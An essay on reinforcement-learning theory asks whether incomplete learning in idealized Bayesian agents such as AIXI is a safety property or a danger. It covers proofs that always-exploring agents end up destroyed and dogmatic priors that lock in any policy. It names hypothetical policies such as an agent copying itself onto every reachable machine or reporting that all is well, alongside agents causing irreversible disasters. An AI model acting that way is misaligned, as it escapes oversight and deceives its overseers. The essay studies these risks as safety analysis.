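# Whether incomplete learning makes idealized AI agents safer or more dangerous

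## Why a rational agent may stop experimenting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with how agents learn to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next action. At every step it can exploit, by taking the action it believes is best, or explore, by trying one whose results it knows less well. Exploring gives up reward now but may bring more later. An agent that weighs this trade-off correctly will sometimes find that no further test is worth making, and some of its beliefs about untried actions may still be false when it stops. Economists call this outcome incomplete learning.

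People who think about the safety of AI disagree on whether incomplete learning is a good trait in an artificial agent or a bad one. In 2015, members of an online forum were discussing an idealized agent that refuses any experiment for which it expects a large enough punishment, and one of them tried the same reasoning on people. It would make a person unlikely to experiment with suicide, which is good. It would also make a person unlikely to experiment with giving up a religion, or with breaking any other taboo that carries a frightening threat, which is bad. The reasoning is identical in the two cases. The fear of death is accurate and the fear behind the taboo may well not be, but someone who acts on both fears never runs the experiment that would tell them apart. (People do have other sources of evidence, such as watching what happens to others.)

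### Beliefs, plans and the worth of a test

The idealized agents in this debate are mathematical objects that a few definitions specify completely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives these definitions in a very general form. The history is the list of all past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. A fixed policy can still describe an agent that learns, because it can give one action after many successes and another after many failures.

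A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent starts with many world-models and gives each a probability, and these starting probabilities are its prior. When evidence comes in, the agent applies Bayes's rule. It multiplies each world-model's probability by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the results so they total 1. These new probabilities are its posterior. An important consequence for incomplete learning is that if two world-models assigned the same probability to everything the agent has seen, the odds between them stay the same as in the prior.

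Rewards may go on forever, so their sum could be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ puts values on the same scale as rewards, so a reward of 1/2 at every step has a value of 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. Leike calls a stretch of this kind the agent's effective horizon. Rewards beyond it count for very little.

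A Bayes-optimal agent scores each policy by its average value across the world-models, weighted by their current probabilities:

expected value of a policy = Σ (posterior of world-model) × (value of the policy in that world-model)

The agent then follows the policy with the highest score. The formula contains no separate term for curiosity and doesn't need one, because a policy can include instructions such as "try this once, and if the reward is high, keep doing it". The score of a policy that includes a test therefore reflects the full value of what the agent would do with the result.

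Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has one option that reliably pays 1/2 at every step, and another it has never tried. The untried option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives probability p to the pleasant possibility. A single trial settles the matter. If the option pays, the agent stays with it and has a value of 1. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to the reliable option, which leaves it with 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The plan "test once" is therefore worth

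p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.45,

and this beats 1/2 whenever p is greater than 1/11. An agent that ignored the worth of information, and looked only at the next reward, would demand a p above 1/2. So the Bayes-optimal agent is far more willing to experiment than a merely greedy one. It still has a limit, though. With p at 1/20 the test is worth 0.4775, the agent declines it, and it declines it again at every later step because nothing has happened to change p. If the option would in fact have paid 1, the agent goes on collecting half of what it could have had.

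For a general discount factor γ, the limit is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). More patient agents have lower limits (1/101 at γ = 0.99), but the limit stays above zero for every γ below 1. The agent in this example has a false fear, meaning that it believes an untried action is worse than it is. A false hope is the opposite error. Here, a strong enough false hope leads the agent to run the test that refutes it.

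The classic result of this kind comes from economics. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each price. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a later study of the same problem, he showed that the seller's position is often analogous to a two-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose the seller tries the better of two prices and meets a run of customers who don't buy. The seller's estimate of demand at that price falls, and the other price now looks better. Eventually, the expected loss of sales from testing the first price again outweighs the value of what the seller might learn. The seller then offers only the other price and learns nothing more about the first. A seller who acts rationally and follows the optimal plan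 can therefore settle permanently on the wrong price because of bad luck. Economists later extended the finding to sellers with a much wider choice of prices.

### An agent that tests, fails and stops

In the two-option case above, the agent either tests immediately or never tests. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example, called "Bayesian Agent Stops Exploring", in which an agent begins by experimenting and later stops.

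The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives a reward of 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. There is one world-model for each possible i, counting from 0, and one for "never". The agent gives probability 1/2 to "never" and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) for step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on.

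Always taking action 0 is worth 1/2 in every one of these world-models. Another plan is to test action 1 at step 0, keep taking it if the test succeeds, and otherwise return to action 0 forever. With probability 1/4 the test succeeds and the value is 1. With probability 3/4 it fails and the value is 0.45, because the agent has given up one reward of 1/2. The plan is therefore worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent has to explore at the start of its life. Cohen and colleagues don't work out the best plan, but the argument only requires that some plan with a test beats the plan without one.

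Suppose next that the agent tests action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every world-model in which action 1 starts to pay at step 100 or earlier. What remains is "never", which had a prior of 1/2, and all the later starting steps, which together had a prior of only 1/204. After rescaling, the agent gives 102/103 to "never" and 1/103 to everything else. Consider any plan that tests again at some later step. If "never" is true, the plan is worth at most 0.45. If it is false, the plan is worth at most 1, and even this is generous, because the new test might still come too early. So the plan is worth no more than

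(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 the agent gets by leaving action 1 alone. The agent never tests again.

Step 100 is a comfortable choice rather than the point at which the change happens. The same calculation works for a failed test at any step:

| Step of the last failed test | Probability that action 1 will ever pay | Most that another test could be worth | Worth of never testing again |
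|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.633 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 0.519 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1/11 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1/23 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1/103 | 0.455 | 0.5 |

The limit of 1/11 from the simpler case appears again at step 8. Whatever its details, the best plan allows for at most one failed test after that step. A discount factor of 0.99 would move the boundary to step 98, so testing would end later but would still end.

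If action 1 really never pays, the agent has the right belief and stopped experimenting at a sensible time. But suppose action 1 starts to pay at step 200. From then on, the agent could double its reward by switching to action 1, but it never will. Action 0 yields 1/2 under both world-models, so taking it gives the agent no evidence about which one is true. After a million steps, the agent is as sure that action 1 never pays as it was at step 101.

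### AIXI and the limits of learning from one's own actions

This agent has one open question and a simple set of possible answers. The standard test of whether a richer agent would also stop experimenting is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, which are those whose behaviour a computer program could generate, including random ones. Its prior favours simpler world-models. If the shortest program for a world-model is K bits long, its prior weight is proportional to 2^−K, so each additional bit halves it. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful in theory because its shortcomings cannot be due to a lack of computing power or a failure to consider the right hypothesis.

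AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). Leike proves a general form of the first claim, which holds for any policy and any true environment to which the prior gives nonzero probability. As long as the agent follows the policy, the value it expects from the policy converges, with probability 1, to the policy's true value.

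That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the policy the agent follows and doesn't show that the policy is good. Another policy might be worth far more. If the agent undervalues that other policy, it won't follow it, and so won't gather the evidence that would raise the estimate.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an exact standard for judging this. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best attainable from its current situation. The strong version requires the shortfall to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time. A weakly optimal agent may therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

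Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it doesn't, and that no other fixed prior would help. In Leike's version of the result, there is a computable environment where, from some step onwards, AIXI's expected reward stays exactly 1/2 below the best attainable, on a scale from 0 to 1.

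In rough outline, the proof Leike presents uses an environment where one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and the other sends the agent down a corridor with no reward. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor, so that it covers nearly all of the future the agent cares about. If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, the true value of its future would be close to zero on each entry, and closer each time. By the convergence guarantee, the value AIXI expects on those occasions would also have to approach zero.

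But the correct world-model of this environment never makes a wrong prediction, so its probability never falls below its starting value, w. In that world-model the steady action is worth 1/2, so AIXI always has a plan it values at w/2 or more, and it won't choose one it values at next to nothing. It must therefore eventually stop visiting the corridor. A second environment could behave exactly like the first up to that point but have the neglected action pay 1 from then on. AIXI has the same history in both, so it makes the same choices, and in the second it misses half of the attainable reward forever.

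Orseau calls this the good enough effect, in which the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents settle the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in a principled way. The result is consistent with that assumption, because the agent stops exploring as a result of settling the trade-off in a principled way. Orseau took much the same view in a second paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), writing that AIXI can be suboptimal "in a certain sense" but that its behaviour "is still the most rational one".

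### When a test cannot be undone

If the agent stops too early by this standard, an obvious remedy is to make it explore more. Leike describes agents that explore more and reach some form of asymptotic optimality. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a world-model at random from its posterior, acts for an effective horizon as if that model were true, and then draws again. Because the true world-model always retains some probability, the agent keeps returning to it and learning what the best policy for that model would bring.

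Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how much harm a failed test can do. In the examples so far, the agent loses only some reward, because the seller can change the price back and the agent that presses button 1 can press button 0 at the next step. But an environment may contain a trap, a situation from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's with two possible environments. In one, action α leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent's first action decides where it ends up, and it has no experience to guide that choice. Whichever action it takes leads to hell in one of the two environments, so no learning method does well in both.

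Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. Leike defines an environment as ergodic if the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, whatever policy it follows. Cohen and colleagues use a looser definition, which only requires that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Under either definition, an ergodic environment has no traps, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

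Leike cites a theorem of Hutter's that a Bayes-optimal agent does end up acting optimally if its world-models are all ergodic Markov decision processes and its effective horizon grows without limit. Bayes-optimality therefore doesn't always make an agent stop experimenting too early. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, which contains no trap, the agent stops because it discounts the future at a fixed rate and a success has become too unlikely to make up for the reward lost by experimenting. In the case of suicide, or of a taboo that threatens damnation, the person holds back because the test might be their last. This second motive matters more in the dispute about AI safety, because the worrying experiments are the irreversible ones.

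Traps also make asymptotic optimality an odd standard. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent meets it even after entering an inescapable trap, because no policy would do any better from there. Worse, an agent that must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to explore the traps too, in case one of them leads to a large reward. Leike puts the dilemma in a form suggested by Toby Ord: either the agent ends up in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a childhood memory of one of them, who used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

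In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that designers should prefer Bayes-optimal agents to asymptotically optimal ones. The reply from the paper's side was that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe better, but won't necessarily strike the right balance. How much such an agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Leike and Hutter's earlier dogmatic prior is an extreme case. An agent with this prior expects zero reward forever after any departure from one chosen policy.

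The child was right about jumping without having to try it. The mathematics does not ensure that an artificial agent's untested beliefs will be as sound. Some see incomplete learning as a safety property that follows from rational planning, because the agent never tries what it believes to be catastrophic. Others see it as a danger, because the agent may hold false beliefs about its overseers, about people or about strategies it has never tried, and nothing it chooses to do will ever correct them.

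## The case that not experimenting keeps an agent safe

People who regard incomplete learning as a safety property usually argue that the alternative is dangerous. An agent that can never get stuck with a false belief has to keep testing, even things it believes to be deadly. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated". In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the online post announcing the paper, one of them concluded that exploration isn't safe, so an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted party.

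### Three agents that never stop exploring

Cohen and colleagues single out the asymptotically optimal designs Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. All three hold a prior over the computable environments and update it by Bayes's rule, as AIXI does, but they sometimes depart from the plan with the highest expected reward, which AIXI always follows.

The two-action example from the previous section shows the difference. Once action 1 has failed at step 100, the probability that it will ever produce a reward is 1/103, and the Bayes-optimal agent takes action 0 from then on.

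A Thompson sampling agent, which acts on one randomly drawn world-model at a time, does come back to action 1. In 102 of 103 draws, it gets the world-model in which action 1 never pays, and it stays with action 0. But by step 10,000, nearly all of the remaining 1/103 belongs to world-models in which action 1 has already started to pay. When the agent draws one of these, it takes action 1. If each draw lasts for an effective horizon of 44 steps, the next test comes after about 4,500 steps on average. Each failed test makes another less likely (a failure at step 10,000 lowers the probability to 1/10,003), but the probability never reaches zero, so with probability 1 there is always another test. If action 1 has been paying since step 200, the agent discovers this and switches permanently.

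The same mechanism works in richer environments. The agent returns to the true world-model, but it also samples false ones that predict even higher reward, and it discovers that they are wrong by acting on them. Tests that lose reward take up a shrinking share of its time, which makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal.

BayesExp, as described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), explores deliberately rather than at random. The agent first calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon if learning were its only goal. It measures this by information gain, the expected distance between its beliefs before and after. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, the agent spends a whole effective horizon following the most informative policy it can find. Otherwise it acts like a Bayes-optimal agent. The threshold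 falls towards zero over time.

In the two-action example, a late test of action 1 yields about 0.08 bits of information, where a fair coin toss yields one bit. The Bayes-optimal agent won't give up half a unit of reward for that information. BayesExp compares the information only with its threshold, so it runs the test once the threshold drops below 0.08 bits. During these bursts of exploration, it ignores reward and counts danger against a plan only to the extent that a ruined agent would learn less. The bursts become rarer because the designers give the agent a prior with finite entropy, or finite total uncertainty, which leaves only a finite amount to learn.

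Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, comes from an earlier paper by Cohen and others, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). It also measures expected information gain, but it considers exploratory bursts of many lengths and starts them at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strong version of asymptotic optimality, in which the shortfall itself shrinks to zero, if it discounts the future geometrically or in a similar way. Lattimore and Hutter reported in 2011 that no agent could meet the strong version. The results probably differ because their proof dealt with agents that never choose at random.

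Simpler methods don't explore enough to meet either standard in every computable environment. A common one, ε-greedy exploration, has the agent take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action it rates highest. Suppose ε is 1/t at step t, and an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent explores the opportunity about once on average and may never explore it. Reducing ε more slowly would help here but would fail for even rarer opportunities.

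### Why such an agent tries everything

The theorem rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything Lemma. In the lemma, a context is any kind of situation that a computer program could recognise from the agent's history, such as "standing at the edge of a roof". The lemma is that if a context recurs forever, then for any policy that a computer could carry out and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps in a row from that context infinitely many times.

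The proof is by contradiction. It starts with a single action, m = 1, and assumes that the agent keeps finding itself at the edge of a roof but only ever jumps three times. It then constructs a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth jump and gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step after it. A computer could also generate this second environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too.

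The agent never makes a fourth jump, so it has the same experiences and behaves identically in both environments. But in the second environment, every visit to the edge is a chance to secure a value of 1, and the agent never takes it. Its shortfall never shrinks to zero, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal after all. The same argument works for any other number of jumps, so no finite number is enough.

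Longer sequences follow by induction. If the agent performs the first m − 1 steps of a sequence infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from completing the sequence, and the argument about the roof applies to that last step. In the discussion under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter on AI alignment, gave a more gruesome example of the reasoning. The agent can never rule out that chopping off its arm at the very next step would bring maximal reward forever.

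The proof needs an assumption about the real environment. If the agent already had a value close to 1 there, it would lose almost no value by refusing to jump, and there would be no contradiction. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. It still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, and rules out only near-maximal rewards that fill nearly the whole effective horizon.

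Designers could break the assumption deliberately. If they decided to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever, and built it to recognise that decision, it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy. It wouldn't help with the three designs above, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is within reach. Breaking the assumption is therefore less useful for avoiding exploration than one might expect, at least for the agents described so far.

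The other requirement, that the agent succeed in every computable environment, is easier to question. The environment that rewards the fourth jump is bizarre, and nobody has any reason to believe it exists. A reader of the online post similarly objected that the result concerns an agent that must do well in any possible universe, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow. He was confident that they wouldn't change, so he thought he could get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration.

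The reply conceded part of this. An optimal policy for the true environment exists, and someone who knew it could follow it. But people don't know it, and under more realistic kinds of uncertainty they must still either give up knowledge, along with the good policies it might reveal, or risk destruction. The reply's example was slowing down science in areas where a discovery might be ruinous. That seems a fair description of the dilemma, but it is no longer a theorem, because the proof requires the agent to take the fourth jump seriously, and a person weighing a risky line of research doesn't have to take every conceivable payoff seriously.

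Giving some probability to every computable environment also doesn't cause the problem by itself. AIXI does this, even for the environment that rewards the fourth jump, but the lemma doesn't apply to AIXI because it can judge that environment too improbable to act on.

### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable context from which following a fixed policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy exploration). By the Try Everything Lemma, the agent follows that policy from that context infinitely often. Each attempt fails to produce the event with probability at most 1 − ε, and these probabilities multiply. If ε is 1/1,000, the chance that the event still hasn't happened is at most 37 per cent after 1,000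 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000, and it falls to zero in the limit.

This proves that, for strongly asymptotically optimal agents, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, which can neglect occasions that make up a vanishing share of their time. An event might therefore never happen if the opportunity arises only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. But if the opportunity keeps coming up in some steady fraction of all steps, the event will happen.

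The result about the cat follows when the event is "the agent gets destroyed". The authors deliberately don't fix a definition of destruction. It could mean that every future reward is 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Both definitions have drawbacks. For example, an agent might start a copy of itself on another machine before the original loses all contact with the world, and on some theories of personal identity it would then have survived. For sceptical readers, the authors offer a definition based on human judgement. An agent counts as destroyed if you, shown its history at a computer terminal and asked whether it has been destroyed, would answer "yes" with a probability above 0.9.

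The second possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that after a certain time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it, even with a small probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot would lose a great deal, since almost any real power over the physical world includes the power to destroy oneself. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient this power. Shah thought an agent was rather unlikely to reach a state where its destruction was physically impossible, and so expected destruction in most cases.

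This goes further than earlier results about traps. Many learning algorithms guarantee low regret, meaning that the agent eventually does about as well as was possible from the beginning. Researchers already knew that these algorithms fall into traps where traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but it is still enough to doom the agent.

The proof also applies to events other than the agent's own destruction, such as a fatal accident to a bystander, a release of poison into a river or the collapse of a power grid. If the agent keeps having a recognisable chance to cause such an event, it eventually will. This holds even for harms that don't reduce the agent's reward, which a Bayes-optimal agent would have no reason to avoid either. The theorem doesn't imply that every possible disaster occurs, because one event may make others permanently impossible. For example,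 an agent that destroys itself early can no longer poison the river. The theorem also doesn't establish the order in which the events occur.

The theorem also gives no time scale. It concerns what happens eventually, and its proof needs infinitely many attempts but does not require them to be frequent. Suppose an agent made its attempts only at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. By step one billion it would have made ten. If each carried a 1/1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk up to that point would be about 1 per cent, although disaster would still be certain in the limit. Under the theorem, an agent that is switched off after a decade might do very little of the fatal exploring, or might do all of it in the first hour. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous a particular design is therefore has to look at how fast it explores.

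Cohen and colleagues tested simplified versions of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq in a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells, all at least five moves from the start, contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Averaged over 20 runs, all three agents did worse than an agent that left its exploring to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the three agents exploring until they fell into traps, so the danger is practical as well as theoretical in a world with this many traps.

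The comparison unfortunately left out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, the one whose restraint is in dispute. Some arithmetic suggests how it would have behaved. All the agents began by treating an unseen cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. On those beliefs, stepping into one carries a 1/4 chance of receiving −30 at every later step, which averages −7.5 per step, while a dispenser offers at most 0.75 per step. An agent that maximised expected reward would therefore refuse to enter any unseen cell if it could stand still, so it would avoid every trap but never find a dispenser. Given how common traps actually were in this grid, refusing would even be correct for any single unknown cell.

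### Whether anyone should want convergence to the truth

Depending on its prior and its experience, AIXI may at some point conclude that further exploration is not worth the risk. "Given our result," Cohen and colleagues write after proving their theorem, "this seems like reasonable behavior." The child who wondered whether he could fly was in the same position, because he could only find out by jumping.

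The theorem shows that an agent in a dangerous world can't have both a guarantee of eventually correcting every serious mistake and a chance of staying alive. Anyone who regards incomplete learning as a safety property can therefore see AIXI's proven lack of asymptotic optimality as the reason it has a chance of surviving, rather than as a defect.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, had argued for much the same conclusion in the 2015 forum discussion about agents that refuse frightening experiments. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who started the discussion, disagreed with him. Armstrong worried that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language that fixes its prior, since an unlucky choice can make it avoid harmless actions forever. He was somewhat reassured that an agent that explores enough and survives will converge on the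 right environment whatever language its designers chose.

Dai focused on the words "if it survives". To converge under every prior, the agent must try every possible course of action over time, so it could survive only where no action could kill it. He asked what value Armstrong saw in the result beyond the mathematical. Armstrong answered that it pointed towards an agent like AIXI that balances exploring and exploiting. Dai replied that nobody should want an AI meant to be safe to converge under every prior, because it would at some point try actions that were very likely to destroy it or do something worse, such as destroying the universe. He preferred an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward, with a better prior, so that it explores and declines to explore in ways that people would find reasonable.

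Armstrong described two unsatisfactory extremes. A universal explorer would figure everything out, except that it will almost certainly kill itself first. An AIXI with a bad prior survives for a long time but remains stuck in its false beliefs. He thought the ideal would be to establish a minimum rate of exploration high enough for an agent to escape such beliefs.

Dai answered that no such minimum could be right for every prior, and he gave an example from physics. Two theories fit all observations so far, and an experiment would tell them apart, but if the first theory is true, the experiment destroys the universe. Whether to run it has to depend on how probable the first theory is. Suppose the present situation has a value of 0.5, a destroyed universe has a value of 0, and the knowledge gained from a harmless experiment would raise the value to 0.6. If the first theory has probability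 p, running the experiment has an expected value of (1 − p) × 0.6, which exceeds 0.5 only if p is below 1/6. An agent that puts p at 1/10 should run the experiment, and an agent that puts it at 3/10 should refuse, even if both have seen the same evidence. A rule that forced both to explore at the same rate would be wrong for at least one of them.

Armstrong held that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory, and that the rate might be easier to get right in practice, though he called this only an impression. Someone replied that a prior is far more flexible because it can make an agent explore more after one set of observations and less after another, which a single rate can't do. Armstrong accepted that the two would differ in practice, but still thought people would find a simple exploration rate easier to understand.

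Dai has the stronger argument about what to aim for. When some experiments are irreversible, designers can't set how much an agent explores separately from what it believes about those experiments. But this doesn't resolve Armstrong's worry. Dai's remedy requires a prior that is good in some sense that "universal" doesn't capture, and he didn't define such a prior. Some participants doubted that a correct prior exists. Telling designers to use a better prior is sound advice, but it is of little use without a way to identify one.

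Shah agreed with the paper that an agent which must never cause a disaster needs help from someone who already knows how to avoid one, but he thought one kind of exploration could still be safe. If an agent has a good model of the world and is reasonably confident in it, it can look for questions where it is unsure of the answer but sure that no answer would do permanent damage, and explore those. For example, Shah often doesn't know whether he will like a dish, but he is quite confident that it won't poison him. Such an agent stays ignorant about some dangerous matters but learns a great deal about everything else. The theorem is no reason to give up this kind of exploration, although the agent needs a sound model before it starts.

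### How far a Bayes-optimal agent's caution reaches

The theorem shows that exploring enough to be certain of the truth is fatal in a dangerous world, which supports part of the safety argument. The argument also depends on a Bayes-optimal agent limiting its exploration enough to stay safe, which the theorem does not address.

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the action with the highest expected value and gives no extra weight to disaster. One common version of the safety claim, that the agent never tries what it believes to be catastrophic, is therefore true only if the agent is certain of the catastrophe or sees too little to gain. Suppose the agent now receives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and believes that an irreversible action has a 40 per cent chance of destroying it, with a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance of bringing a reward of 1 at every step forever. The action is worth 0.6,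 more than the 0.5 from carrying on as before, so the agent takes it. An agent that receives only 0.1 at every step would accept any risk of destruction below 90 per cent for the same reward. The danger an agent tolerates thus depends on how well it is doing and how much it believes it could gain.

Small risks can also add up. An agent might accept a 1/1,000 chance of disaster because the likely benefit is worth it, and later accept another for the same reason. If it does this a thousand times, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. A Bayes-optimal agent will have accounted for the accumulated risk in its planning, and may still judge it worth taking. Its designers may disagree, particularly if the disaster would harm them too.

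False fear keeps an agent away from things that might have been useful, which is an acceptable loss under the argument for safety, but false hope can lead an agent to do something disastrous. A participant in the 2015 discussion imagined an agent whose prior gives a large weight to an environment identical to our universe, except that lots of good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No ordinary experience counts against this belief, because the two environments look the same until the sun explodes. The agent is perfectly Bayes-optimal, yet it will blow up the sun if it ever acquires the means, and will learn only afterward that it was wrong.

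The same procedure can lead an agent to refuse to jump off a roof or to plan to blow up the sun, depending on its prior. Cohen and colleagues point to human children, whose parents let them break an arm but not a neck. They write that by the end of childhood, a person's beliefs are supposed to be accurate enough that she never mistakes a deadly unknown for a safe one. A new agent has had no such childhood and starts with whatever prior its designers gave it. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, the reference computer used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter conclude that this makes AIXI only "a relative theory".

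## The case that untested beliefs make an agent dangerous

Leike and Hutter constructed priors that make AIXI behave badly, and concluded that AIXI is a relative theory. The most drastic is the dogmatic prior, which makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it ever departs from one chosen policy. This belief may be completely false, but an agent that never departs from the policy never finds out. The argument that incomplete learning is dangerous starts from this construction because it works for harmful policies as well as harmless ones.

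### A prior that enforces any policy

The theorem concerns universal priors, which give every computable environment some positive probability. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π and any small positive number ε, some universal prior makes π's action the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and still expects more than ε from following it.

The proof takes an ordinary universal prior and mixes in a large dose of one special world-model, the "hell" environment. While the agent does what π prescribes, the hell environment produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior assigns to them. From the agent's first departure onwards, it produces a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 1/2 to the hell environment and ε/2 to the ordinary prior. (The weights total less than 1, but only their ratio affects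 what the agent does.)

With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 for the hell environment and 0.005 for the ordinary prior, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of hell. While the agent follows π, both assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a billion steps.

At each step, the agent compares following π with departing from it. The hell environment and the ordinary prior give the same predictions for following π, so the dogmatic agent values π exactly as an agent with the ordinary prior would. The theorem assumes that this value is above 0.01. If the agent departs, its value is zero in the hell environment and at most 1, the highest possible value, under the ordinary prior, which has a weight of 1/101. Departing is therefore worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is less than the value of following π. For a general ε in place of 0.01, the limit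 is ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε.

The agent departs from its policy only when it expects very little reward from continuing, and how little depends on the alternatives. If the ordinary prior values the best alternative at 0.6, departing is worth 0.6/101, or about 0.006. An agent that expects 0.02 from its policy will then keep to it, although the ordinary prior values the alternative at thirty times as much. If the agent eventually departs and the threat was false, the first observation or reward that doesn't fit the hell environment rules that environment out.

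Overseers could in principle make the agent break away by withholding reward until obedience looks worthless. A participant in the 2015 forum discussion, who had worked out a similar example, thought this might be impossible in practice if ε is small enough. An occasional stray reward, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, might keep the agent's expectations above the threshold.

The dogmatic agent learns well in other respects. Since the hell environment copies the ordinary prior's predictions while the agent follows π, the agent learns what following π brings as well as any AIXI does. Its forecasts of its own future become accurate, and anyone who tested them would find nothing wrong. But an agent with a dogmatic prior may never try anything other than π, whereas the seller and the two-action agent from the first section tried an option and gave up on it after bad luck.

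The policy can be "do nothing". It can also be "follow your overseers' instructions", which is why a dogmatic prior could serve as a safeguard. But the theorem applies equally to "copy yourself onto every machine you can reach" and "report that all is well", as long as the policy keeps earning more than ε.

If the agent only has to follow the policy for a limited period, the policy need not earn any reward. Over 44 steps there are only finitely many possible histories, and after each of them π still has some positive value under the ordinary prior. Setting ε below the smallest of these values makes the agent follow π for all 44 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, so the agent's value is within 0.01 of the policy's in every environment. Leike and Hutter use this to show that AIXI can be about as bad as an agent can be, judged by its average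 performance across computable environments under the ordinary prior. In a milder failure they describe, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly could remain stuck with a policy that gets only every third bit right, when random guessing would get half of them.

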